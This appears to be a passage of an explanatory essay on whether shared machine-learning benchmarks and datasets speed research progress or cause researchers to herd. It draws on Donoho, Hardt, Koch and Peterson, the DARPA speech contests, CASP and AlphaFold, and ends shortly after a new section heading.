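# Do shared benchmark datasets drive progress in machine learning, or cause herding?

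## Shared datasets, benchmarks and the terms of the dispute

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers usually judge a new method by running it on a public dataset that many others have already used and comparing the scores. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call this the field's "iron rule", a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, meaning that researchers accept a new algorithm largely because it beats the best score so far.

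Some credit shared datasets and benchmarks with the speed of recent progress. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, traces the advances in image recognition, translation and protein structure to sharing data, sharing code and competing on fixed challenges. He thinks other techniques could have filled the role of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Others think shared benchmarks draw researchers to the same problems and methods and leave too little attention for alternatives. *Position* (2026) makes this case and asks the field to value ideas above small gains in score.

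Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks both drove progress and caused herding. In their history, AI research made its most dramatic progress after it let outsiders set narrow, measurable goals, and largely for that reason. The same change produced a monoculture, in which one approach has displaced nearly all others. Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts nearly every complaint from the critics but still concludes that benchmarks worked; he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Specialists in narrower fields also report both benefits and harms. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), written for researchers who simulate matter atom by atom, credits benchmarks with lower barriers to entry and better predictions.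 It also warns that once funding and publication depend on a score, researchers build models to suit the score, sometimes at the expense of the problems that matter in practice.

### How a benchmark works

Suppose a group collects 12,000 photographs and labels each one "cat" or "dog". It publishes 10,000 of them as a training set, which any method may learn from. The other 2,000 form the test set, which researchers keep out of training and use only to score finished models. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course note, explains that the data is split because a learning system is meant to handle data it has not seen before, and a system that already had every answer could look them up.

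One team trains a method on the 10,000 photographs and labels 1,800 of the 2,000 test photographs correctly, an accuracy of 90%. A second team trains a different method on the same photographs and gets 1,840 right, or 92%. That score is now the state of the art, the best reported so far on this benchmark. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods by their score on one benchmark.

A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset that represents the task, and a metric for ranking methods. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, point out that a task has two definitions. One describes in words how the output relates to the input (tell cats from dogs), and the other is the list of input and output pairs in the dataset. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass and no cat does, a method can score well by recognising grass, without learning to tell cats from dogs.

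The score itself is an average. For a model f and n test examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct label yᵢ,

error(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first team's error is 200/2,000, or 0.10. Researchers care about a different quantity, the expected error: how often the model would go wrong on an endless supply of photographs from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make the test error a sound estimate of it. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. With 100 test photographs instead of 2,000, the second team's two-point lead would rest on two photographs.

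Everyday practice makes it hard to keep a test set independent of the models it evaluates. Researchers test a model, adjust it, test it again on the same examples and keep the version that scores best, so the test set gradually influences the models' design. Researchers worry that this leads to adaptive overfitting, in which gains on a test set come from its repeated use and disappear on fresh data.

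Yann LeCun, who helped create the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reproduces a snapshot from February 1999, in which error rates range from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. A rival technique, the support vector machine, reached 0.8%. The best current methods classify about 99.87% of the digits correctly. MNIST has reached saturation, meaning that top models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them.

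### Material and yardstick

A shared dataset gives anyone material for training models, including people who could never have afforded to collect it, and gives everyone a common basis for comparing results. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes both uses, and says that stable points of comparison align a community on what counts as an advance. Barocas and colleagues identify six roles for datasets. Two of these, providing training data and providing pre-training data (examples that give a model a head start before it learns its real task), fall under the first use, while tracking progress and comparing models fall under the second. The remaining two, supplying realistic data for the study of algorithms in general and spurring progress in one domain, involve both.

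A field can have either shared data or a common task without the other. Donoho treats data sharing, code sharing and competitive challenges as separate ingredients, and asks what happens to a field that lacks one of them. With shared data and code but no challenge, researchers explore and report what they find, but no defined task focuses a wide audience on improving one number. Some clinical research has a task and a measure but no shared data. Teams there can agree on what to predict about patients, and publish their algorithms and results, while the records stay private.

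Research on large models of satellite and other geographic data currently has many benchmarks but no agreed standard. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examines 152 papers and finds that they report results on 401 different benchmarks. Of 143 papers compared on this point, 50 used none of the ten most common benchmarks. The published results therefore don't include the numbers needed to rank the models fairly.

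Evidence about a dataset's value as research material may not apply to its use for ranking researchers. If a government opens an archive and more people publish discoveries from it, we learn that the archive was valuable, but not whether ranking those people by a single score would help or hurt them. Likewise, proof that leaderboards steer researchers toward certain designs would not be a reason to restrict access to the data.

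Benchmarks do influence which methods researchers pursue, and the choice of benchmark matters. Barocas and colleagues recall that support vector machines kept pace with neural networks on the digit benchmarks of the 1990s, which they give as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks clearly outperformed support vector machines only on later, larger benchmarks. This account doesn't isolate the effect of the scores from other influences at the time, but it shows how a test too easy to separate two methods could affect which one researchers worked on.

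### Three claims that travel together

Complaints about herding in machine learning usually contain three claims:

- Concentration: a few datasets account for most use.
- Herding: researchers choose a problem or method because others have chosen it or succeeded with it.
- Cost: as a result the group tries fewer options than would serve it best, and the field loses by it.

Critics normally use "herding" to refer to both researchers' motive for using the same datasets and the harm that results. The two need different evidence, so it helps to argue about them separately.

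Koch and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2020, most research communities concentrated their use on fewer and fewer datasets. Counting dataset use cannot show why researchers made their choices, a problem that economists who study financial markets met long before anyone raised it about machine learning. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) defines herding by comparing what an investor does with what she would have done without knowing others' decisions. She herds if she would have invested but decides against it on finding that others stayed out, or if she would have stayed out but buys because others are buying.

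They give the example of 100 investors, of whom 20 privately think an investment is worthwhile and 80 do not. If the investors pooled their opinions, they would stay out. But they decide one after another and see only each other's actions, and the first few to decide happen to be optimists. Some pessimists take those purchases as a sign that the buyers know something, so they buy too, which persuades more pessimists. Most of the 100 may end up investing, even though 80 of them had thought it a bad investment.

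Bikhchandani and Sharma contrast this with "spurious herding", in which people who face similar problems with similar information make similar choices. When interest rates rise suddenly and many investors sell shares, each may be responding to the rates rather than to other investors. They regard that outcome as efficient. They also warn that using data to distinguish the two kinds of herding is hard and may be impossible. Earlier empirical researchers often didn't try. They looked for clustered trades and interpreted any they found as herd behaviour, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015).

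Convergence can be mistaken for herding in machine learning too. If every laboratory compared the two cat-and-dog methods on its own photographs, found the second one better, and switched, nearly every paper would use it within a year. A count of papers would show extreme concentration, but this would not be herding, because each laboratory would have made the same choice without knowing what the others did.

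Researchers can converge on datasets in this way too. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) calls for more use of neglected driving datasets and considers the objection that the popular ones may be more reliable. It concedes that the community has no systematic way to tell which neglected datasets are poor and which are valuable but specialised. Until that is known, heavy use of a few driving datasets could reflect either herding or good judgement.

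Exploration means trying options of unknown value, while exploitation means using the best option already known. A laboratory with a month of computing time could tune the leading method for a near-certain gain of half a point, or it could test an untried idea with a one-in-twenty chance of a ten-point gain and otherwise no gain. The expected gain is about half a point either way. But if the new idea works and the laboratory publishes it, every other laboratory can build on the result, so testing it is worth more to the field than to the laboratory. A field can therefore explore too little even when each laboratory chooses sensibly for itself and none imitates another.

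In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) report a laboratory experiment in which revealing the value of one attractive project led to fewer breakthroughs. They attribute the drop to free-riding, where people leave the search to others.

Herding can also do little harm. Followers sometimes settle on the best method available, and researchers who all use one dataset can compare their results, which the satellite researchers cannot easily do. Anyone who claims that herding does harm has to weigh that benefit against the options that went untried, and there is little evidence for measuring what those options would have achieved.

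### A short timeline

- From 1986: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, paid for shared speech recordings and graded its speech-recognition projects on them. One collection, TIMIT, appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers.
- 1987: David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a set of datasets online for anyone to download. The UCI archive now holds more than 500, most of them small tables.
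- 1998: MNIST offered 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing.
- 2009: CIFAR-10 collected tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report scores on it.
- 2009: ImageNet opened with about 5,000 categories of photographs from the web. Its yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and brought deep learning to prominence in 2012. Researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean the 1,000-category data from that year's contest.
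- From about 2019: test suites for language models, such as SuperGLUE, combined several tasks into one score. Another, MMLU, consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level.

Datasets later in this list serve less as material for research and more as tests. UCI began as a store of material, and *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how such archives later acquired leaderboards. ImageNet served both purposes on a large scale, since many people who never entered the contest used its pictures to pre-train models for other purposes. The language-model suites are almost entirely tests. The models are trained on text gathered across the web, and Hardt notes that whoever scores them can't know or control what that text included.

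*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that the use of ImageNet peaked in 2022 and that papers presenting new benchmarks now deal overwhelmingly with language models. Researchers can evidently move on from a favourite dataset, but these findings do not show whether they then explore more widely or just concentrate on something else.

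### Where the two views part

Much of the quarrel comes down to six questions of fact.

1. How concentrated is dataset use, and is it becoming more so? Without concentration the charge of herding has little to explain.
2. Are gains on a much-reused dataset real? They might vanish on fresh data. Even if scores fall, the order of the models might hold on other datasets, a property known as ranking transfer. If neither the gains nor the order survived, the case for progress would lose its main measure.
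3. Does a known success make people explore less? This is the mechanism that the charge of herding needs, and experimenters can test it directly.
4. What happens to the amount and variety of research when somebody opens a body of data to everyone? The answer concerns datasets as material, and says little about leaderboards.
5. Have machine learning's methods narrowed, and if so, did benchmarks cause it? Cheaper computing and industrial money are rival explanations.
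6. Does evidence from the years of image recognition carry over to language models, which have no common training set and which researchers rank on many tasks at once?

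## The case that shared datasets drive progress

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, has explained in some detail how shared datasets could speed up machine learning research. His explanation relies on a condition he calls "frictionless reproducibility", in which a researcher can rerun somebody else's published experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then change something and see whether the result improves.

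### Frictionless reproducibility

A researcher working on the cat-and-dog benchmark might read that another team has reached 92%. She downloads the photographs and the team's code, runs the code, and gets the same score. She then widens one layer of the network, gets 92.4%, and posts her own code with her score. By the end of the week, a third team has combined her change with one of its own. Because the photographs and code are shared, the teams can check each other's results and build on them without spending a month rebuilding each other's systems.

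Donoho contrasts this with the older practice, in which authors published a description of their work and perhaps some code. Readers who tried to repeat it ran into undocumented steps and choices made by hand. If the attempt failed, they couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or they had missed something. Experienced researchers came to distrust most results from other groups.

Donoho holds that rapid progress needs shared data, shared code and open challenges, and that it stalls if any of them is missing. He defines a challenge as a public dataset, a numerical measure of success, a set of competitors and a public leaderboard. In the million-dollar Netflix challenge, which ended in 2009, competitors predicted how viewers would rate films. Everyone had the same data, but teams did not generally share their code, so a team could see that a rival was ahead but could not build on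 the rival's system. Donoho adds that the field may learn nothing from such a contest, because when the entries are close, one made up of many arbitrary adjustments can win by chance.

Donoho says he accepted the need for challenges against his own inclinations. Decades ago he would have predicted that shared data and code would change research, but the effect of challenges surprised him. He argues that a challenge reduces a contribution to one number that anyone can check, which gives strangers a reason to rerun each other's work. He also thinks data, code and challenges achieve little without a community of researchers, because someone working alone can post everything online and see no progress if nobody else cares enough to improve on it.

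Researchers who work this way claim only that certain code, run on a certain dataset, gets a certain score by a certain measure. Donoho counts that narrowness as a virtue, since anyone can verify such a claim. But the score doesn't show why the method works or whether it would work on other data.

Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher, shares Donoho's view of the history and calls frictionless reproducibility the primary driver of the field's progress (Recht, 2025, *metascience of pull requests*). *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility*, his commentary on Donoho's article, likens the practice to a massively parallel search, in which many searchers each try a variation and report back.

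Some invented numbers show why that could work. Suppose any one modification has a 1% chance of beating the current best score. A laboratory that tries one will almost certainly fail. If n laboratories each try a different modification, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which comes to about 95% for 300 laboratories. The winner publishes its code, so all 300 can start the next round from the improved version. Nobody needs a theory of why the modification helped.

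This kind of search stalls if small changes to the current approach no longer raise the score and a better approach would score worse at first, even if 300 laboratories are making small changes. In a passage of his book *The Irrational Decision* that Farrell quotes in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, Recht acknowledges that mathematical rationality has "sweet spots" and suits only some kinds of problem.

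### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

The modern kind of challenge, with fixed measures and a declared winner, dates from the mid-1980s. Much of it began in speech recognition, which had a poor reputation at the time. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had published a letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, in the field's main American journal. He compared the appeal of speech-recognising machines to that of schemes for turning water into petrol or extracting gold from the sea. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. Most researchers, he wrote, behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Pierce's opinion carried weight because he had chaired the committee whose 1966 report led US agencies to cut their spending on machine translation.

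When DARPA began a new round of speech research in the 1980s, it needed a way to fund the work without being misled by promises again. Its programme manager, Charles Wayne, used what researchers now call the common task framework, in which competitors share a task and training data, and a referee scores all of them by one fixed procedure on held-out data. In many DARPA challenges, the referee was the US standards agency, now called NIST, which also prepared the data.

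Speech researchers usually score a system by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaces with other words, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number the speaker said. A system that replaces one word of a ten-word sentence and leaves out another has an error rate of 20%.

In the contests of 1987 and 1988, speech recognition systems from Carnegie Mellon University and BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, competed on the same recordings. Carnegie Mellon's designers had studied how each speech sound appears in the signal and written that knowledge into their program as rules. BBN used a statistical model that represented speech as a chain of hidden states, each corresponding to a piece of a sound. From recorded examples, the program estimated how likely each state was to follow another and which sounds each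 state tended to produce. Given a new recording, it searched for the words most likely to have produced it. BBN's system won, although its engineers had put far less phonetic expertise into it.

Researchers had failed to settle by argument whether speech recognition should rely on rules or statistics, because both sides had a reasonable case. Speech does follow rules, and the statistical model was plainly false as a description of how people talk. But its defenders could reply that nobody would ever write enough rules to cover every speaker. As long as each laboratory tested on its own speakers and vocabulary, anyone could explain away a weak result. Testing on common recordings removed that excuse, and DARPA could compare the scores without judging the theories.

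Koch and Peterson describe this change as a move from "organic" to "formal" evaluation. In organic evaluation, a field slowly judges work through peer review and citation, using many standards such as originality, cost and theoretical interest. In formal evaluation, it chooses one or a few measures in advance and gets a quick, clear result. By their account, AI researchers relied on organic evaluation for three decades and split into quarrelling camps whose projects fell short of their early promise.

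Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, describes machine learning as a field that advances by demonstration alone. A working example is enough to show that a method can predict one thing from another, but claiming that something can't be predicted is a weak argument, because somebody may change the method slightly next week and succeed.

The contest BBN won compared methods that already existed. Researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon had applied similar statistical models to speech in the 1970s, with no shared test to prompt them. So the case is better evidence that shared tests help a field recognise good ideas than that they help researchers come up with them.

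### How a common score speeds up research

Shared datasets make methods easier to compare, because a team with a new method can copy its rivals' scores from a table instead of rebuilding their systems. Recht thinks open code also makes much of the statistical checking done in other sciences unnecessary, because readers don't need ninety pages of robustness checks if they can run the program and decide for themselves. He would impose few rules on researchers, but he wants stronger norms about releasing code, data and models.

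Shared datasets also make it easier for people to contribute. Donoho gives the example of Stephen Ruberg and colleagues, who wanted better ways to identify which patients in a drug trial benefit from the drug. They generated artificial trial data, so that they knew the right answers, and posted the problem on a contest website with a first prize of $30,000. More than 100 competitors entered. Donoho believes that machine learning would have had far fewer serious contributors without this kind of openness. Contributing is only this easy when the computing is affordable, though, and he concedes that training the largest language models costs far more than any university laboratory can pay.

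A leaderboard gives researchers feedback at once, while peer review takes months. Donoho reports that Mark Liberman, a language researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, observed contestants in the earliest challenges falling into a tight loop of adjusting their models and submitting new answers. Each new record led rivals to adjust their models again. Repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its scores also risks adaptive overfitting.

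A score also offers some protection from hype if someone other than the person making the claim computes it. Pierce had complained that glamour and deceit blinded research funders as well as the researchers they funded. An independent test gives funders more to judge by than the researcher's enthusiasm. The protection weakens if the answers leak, which is hard to prevent when companies train models on much of the internet. *Position: AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) therefore recommends running time-limited contests with a steady supply of new tasks, and treating test data as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model.

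Lastly, a shared benchmark lets researchers show publicly that an unfashionable method beats its rivals, without first persuading reviewers that it is respectable. BBN's model won this way, and Recht, while admitting he is being "monocausal", says the ImageNet contest is why people use neural networks today. A benchmark can also hold a method back, as the digit benchmarks of the 1990s may have done to neural networks.

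### Protein folding

Donoho's longest-running example comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids easily, but measuring the shape may take months or years. Since 1994, teams have competed about every two years to predict shapes from sequences in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction.

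The contest is blind. Its organisers pick proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured, or soon will, but have not yet published. Teams submit their predictions before the answers come out, so they can't tune a method to the test. The main score is an average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted positions are within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ is the percentage within two, and so on. A perfect prediction scores 100, and specialists consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

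In 2020 AlphaFold, a deep-learning system from the company DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4 in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Recht finds it fascinating that people declared protein folding solved because of a machine-learning competition. They accepted the result partly because specialists in protein structure had set the test and held the answers, so nobody could attribute AlphaFold's scores to a convenient choice of examples.

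It is less certain that the contest produced the breakthrough. According to DeepMind's own chart, the best team's median score on the hardest class of proteins was about 40 in 2016, little better than ten years before. Both the contest and the public archive of measured structures on which DeepMind later trained AlphaFold had existed throughout that decade. Scores jumped in 2018 and 2020, when DeepMind, a rich company, entered with deep learning. Donoho stresses CASP's three decades of gradual improvement, but he too says that DeepMind won with "overwhelming computational resources". AlphaFold needed the shared data for training. The contest's ranking gave DeepMind a target and a credible assessment of its results, but it's hard to say how much more it contributed.

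### Hardt's version

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that competition on leaderboards has been the main way that machine learning advances, so anyone who accepts that the advances are real must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked. He agrees that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming, and favour models that exploit quirks in the data. He also agrees that they reproduce social biases, depend on poorly rewarded labelling work, and give large companies an advantage.

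Hardt is puzzled that benchmarks worked at all. Statisticians advised researchers to keep test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, where others downloaded and reused the popular ones millions of times. The theory that justified a test set no longer applied, yet ImageNet went on supporting real improvements for nearly a decade. Part of his explanation is that models tend to keep the same ranking on other datasets even when their scores change. He still considers the question open. In his view, the field observed in hindsight that benchmarks had worked, and got away without understanding why "mostly by sheer luck".

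Recht also complains that statistical theory doesn't explain why splitting data into training and test sets works, and that his colleagues would rather invent more statistical tests than find out.

Hardt moves quickly from the claim that progress was real to the claim that benchmarks work. If nearly everyone used benchmarks while the field advanced, then benchmarks were at least compatible with fast progress, but the field might have advanced as fast, or faster, with some other way of judging results.

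### Did the benchmarks cause the progress?

Computing power and funding grew over the same years. Donoho estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much computing capacity as when the smartphone era began, and that specialised chips and better software added a further factor of 1,000. Companies hired thousands of researchers at very high salaries and spent billions on computing. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with much of AI's progress, but they also say that deep learning took over because it made unusually good use of large datasets and faster computers.

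Donoho replies that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to improve performance. In the image and text tasks he has in mind, performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources. If a tenfold increase in computing adds two points of accuracy, the next two points require another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original computing. He also points out that challenges had raised performance on faces, fingerprints and voices from poor to human-level well before deep learning. This second reply is stronger because today's spending can't explain those earlier gains, though cheaper computing might explain some of them, since processors improved throughout the period.

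A comparison between fields would be more informative. Donoho says progress seems notably slower where researchers have only some of his ingredients, but he offers this as an impression, without measurements. The fields also differ in other ways. A problem that researchers can reduce to one number and a public dataset may be easier to begin with. And a field without a benchmark has no record of rising scores, so it may look stagnant even when it isn't.

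The success of the big AI companies complicates Donoho's argument. In 2023 he complained that most of them often withheld their data and models, and he predicted that the open research community would narrow the gap and that brute-force scaling would soon stop producing gains. Two years later Recht relayed researcher David Pfau's view that companies were moving towards stopping publication altogether. The strongest models still come from companies that keep their training data and much of their code private. These companies drew on decades of open research, so their success doesn't refute Donoho's history, but it does make it harder to believe that rapid progress always requires sharing. Some of the early DARPA challenges also weaken that claim, since by Donoho's own account they let competitors keep their methods secret.

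A common measure doesn't guarantee improvement, either. Gelman (2024), in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, reprints remarks by the researcher Jessica Hullman, who agrees that held-out data and common tasks seem to have worked. But she also describes a graph she saw in a talk, which tracked "certified robustness", a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer, on familiar datasets such as ImageNet and MNIST. Paper after paper had set a new record, yet certified robustness had barely improved in seven or eight years.

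Donoho raises some doubts as questions for research. Public datasets may give a skewed picture of the data that exist in the world, and contests give little credit to a method that does almost as well with far fewer resources. He also sees a heavy bias towards methods with convenient code. For tabular data (rows and columns, such as a hospital's or a bank's records), he thinks that methods built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions, often make more sense than deep learning. He suspects that researchers now treat these methods as outdated, partly because deep learning has more polished software. If few people enter tree-based methods in challenges, nobody finds out how they compare. The neglect isn't universal, since tree-based methods have won many contests for tabular data on Kaggle, a commercial competition site.

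Some of Donoho's success stories could also support his opponents' case. He watched a program called Seurat, which analyses gene activity in single cells, spread through biology. Within a few meetings, a collaborator went from asking whether to trust it to insisting that nobody would take their work seriously without it. Donoho examined several competing programs and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to reuse. Similarly, he believes that other designs, which were easier to explain and needed far less computation, could have matched the score of the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. If somebody had entered one of them, he believes, the decade of money and talent that followed might have gone there instead.

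## The case that shared datasets cause herding

Critics of benchmarks can also use Donoho's guess about the 2012 ImageNet contest, since it implies that one result can commit a field to a single approach. Most of these critics accept that benchmarks sped the field up, but they object that researchers keep improving whatever already scores well and neglect ideas whose value doesn't show up in a score.

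A few critics concede much less. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) attack their fellow computational linguists' growing obsession with tables of scores. They consider the tables irrelevant to knowledge, bad for the environment and likely to worsen social inequality.

### Irises and mushrooms

The complaint predates deep learning's success. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. Of the 148 that reported experiments, 55 used datasets from the UCI archive, and 34 used only UCI or artificial data. Just one explained what its results meant for the subject the data came from.

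Two of the archive's popular datasets describe iris flowers and mushrooms. Wagstaff wrote that researchers had competed for years to classify them, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%, so average accuracy across the two datasets means very little. She also blamed the archive for drawing effort towards classification (sorting examples into categories) and regression (predicting a number). Colleagues told her that young researchers were getting too little practice at turning real-world problems into machine learning tasks.

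Her survey covers one conference in one year, so it can't show that the archive changed what people studied. She also doubted that shared data makes results comparable, which is the main benefit defenders claim. Researchers split the same dataset in different ways and used different measures, so their scores often weren't comparable. A fixed scoring procedure would solve that problem, but it would also strengthen the kind of evaluation that later critics blame for narrowing the field.

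Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, argued that benchmarks can make researchers feel excused from measuring anything beyond a single dataset. Woods also acknowledged that researchers without benchmarks fall back on rhetoric and on anecdotes that nobody can compare.

### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson give the fullest account of how benchmarks could narrow a field. It rests on a distinction between organic evaluation, which is slow and considers many merits, and formal evaluation, which is quick and uses a measure fixed in advance. Organic evaluation of a paper begins with the three to five reviewers who accept it and continues for years as the whole field builds on it or ignores it. Nobody combines its merits into a single score. Formal evaluation requires somebody to choose the task for everyone and standardise the test. Most sciences use both.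 Microbiologists may take years to accept a theory about bacteria, but doctors need a prompt, clear verdict on a treatment based on it, so they test the treatment in a clinical trial.

Suppose a team enters the cat-and-dog benchmark with a method that reaches only 89% accuracy but learns from 500 photographs instead of 10,000 and can show which part of a picture determined its answer. Under organic evaluation, a researcher with few photographs might adopt it, and another might study it for what it reveals about vision. The leaderboard measures only its accuracy, which is three points below the leader's.

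The way researchers present results has changed to match. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed when a method could learn from little data. Koch and Peterson report that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

Once researchers equate significance with record accuracy, they argue, the safest career choice is to start from the leading method and improve it slightly. Suppose a student has time for four projects before applying for jobs. A small change to the leading method sets a record nine times in ten, and an untried idea does so one time in twenty. Four small changes will almost certainly produce at least one record. Four untried ideas will produce one with a probability of

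1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

or 19%. An untried idea that worked might raise the score twenty times as much, but the student only needs a record, and a small one will do. She follows the leading method because others have succeeded with it, and she may also be right that it is the best one available.

In *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a University of Chicago summary of his research, Koch says that when a field evaluates past work, it also affects what people study next through what it chooses to publish and promote.

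Benchmarks attract researchers for reasons other than their careers. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, recounts that Liberman compared the speech researchers' loop of testing and adjusting to gambling and called it addictive, even for those who had at first resented being graded by their funders. Campolo suggests that agreeing on a benchmark lets researchers set aside their theoretical disagreements and compete for higher scores. When scores approach the maximum, they build a harder benchmark and continue. He offers this as a hypothesis for historians and sociologists to develop.

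Koch and Peterson's 2024 preprint mostly treats benchmarks as a condition that helped deep learning grow. The later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes the two as reinforcing each other. Benchmarking rewarded accuracy, which large neural networks were uniquely good at. The networks were also opaque, so researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except their scores, and the scores came to matter more. If that is right, abolishing leaderboards would not bring back the older style of judgement, because reviewers would still face systems they can't interpret.

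Neither version calls benchmarking a failure. The later one credits the monoculture with "breakneck progress" but says it also discouraged work on alternatives with different strengths. In the preprint, Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether monocultures build knowledge better or worse than curiosity-led science. They also describe problems with the system that came before. In the 1980s, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the AI projects they funded, and judged them partly by how nervous the speakers seemed.

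The history Koch and Peterson recount also suggests an objection to their argument. Machine learning had fashions in method well before leaderboards dominated it. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, described how families of methods took turns being popular through some mixture of theoretical appeal, performance and hype. Benchmarks were already spreading in those years, and several approaches flourished alongside them, so benchmarking alone does not reduce a field to one method. Koch and Peterson answer that peer review and theory still had some influence then, and that limited data and computing kept the rival methods roughly level in accuracy.

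### Ideas that find a second use

Sobhan Lotfi, Ava Iranmanesh and ten colleagues make a different argument in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (ICML 2026). They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later became decisive for another. Small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors, for example, became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses. Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and sixty years later Einstein needed it for general relativity. In machine learning, researchers came to train neural networks on graphics chips, which engineers had designed to draw pictures quickly. U-Net, a network built to outline structures in medical images, became the core of programs that generate pictures.

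Nobody could have scored these ideas on their eventual use, because nobody knew what it would be. An idea can be put to a second use only if some people keep publishing on it, teaching it and funding it until the need arises. Lotfi and colleagues argue that when one standard is used to decide what deserves support, fewer of the ideas that fail it survive. They call this loss an "exaptation tax".

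The size of this tax depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Let N be the number of ideas that score badly today, s the share that survive for twenty years, and p the chance that a survivor proves decisive. The expected number of decisive ideas is

N × s × p

Suppose a field has 200 new ideas, half of them survive, and each survivor has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. The field can expect one success. If benchmarks cut the survival rate to one tenth, it can expect 0.2. But this loss would hardly matter if each survivor's chance of success were one in a million, and benchmarks wouldn't have caused it if researchers would have dropped the same ideas anyway.

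The paper's most elaborate example links translation research to protein research. Researchers at the border of machine learning and linguistics developed attention, a technique that lets a network weigh different words in a sentence when producing each word of the translation. Google researchers built it into the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and DeepMind adapted that design for AlphaFold 2. So progress in structural biology depended on linguists having worked in AI. But translation researchers also competed on benchmarks, so the example is better evidence for maintaining separate research communities than for freeing them from benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that benchmark culture can sustain narrow communities.

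They also address the objection that nobody can observe a lost innovation, and that every idea they cite eventually succeeded. They concede that nobody can check a particular case, but compare the problem to conservation, where we think it wise to preserve many species even though we can't say which extinct ones would have proved essential. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can return to a published idea, whereas an extinct species does not come back. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, has roots in control theory, in a Finnish student's 1970 thesis on rounding errors and in a doctoral thesis that dealt with political forecasting. The argument is stronger when it is about the people who know how to make ideas work, because they are easier to lose than published ideas, which rarely disappear altogether.

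Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarking was not a mistake and that it made extremely good use of ideas from earlier, less directed research. They think its drawbacks matter more now because the field has begun asking whether intelligent machines are also safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who marks the test, but people disagree about what "aligned" means, so a benchmark for it may just speed up progress towards whichever definition catches on first. They argue that nobody has yet shown that current safety measures track what people want from them, though they don't claim the measures are worthless.

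### How a benchmark could influence the choice of problem

Benchmarks might narrow research by affecting which problems people choose, which methods they try, who can afford to take part, or what reviewers accept. Critics often treat these as a single effect, but any one of them could occur without the others.

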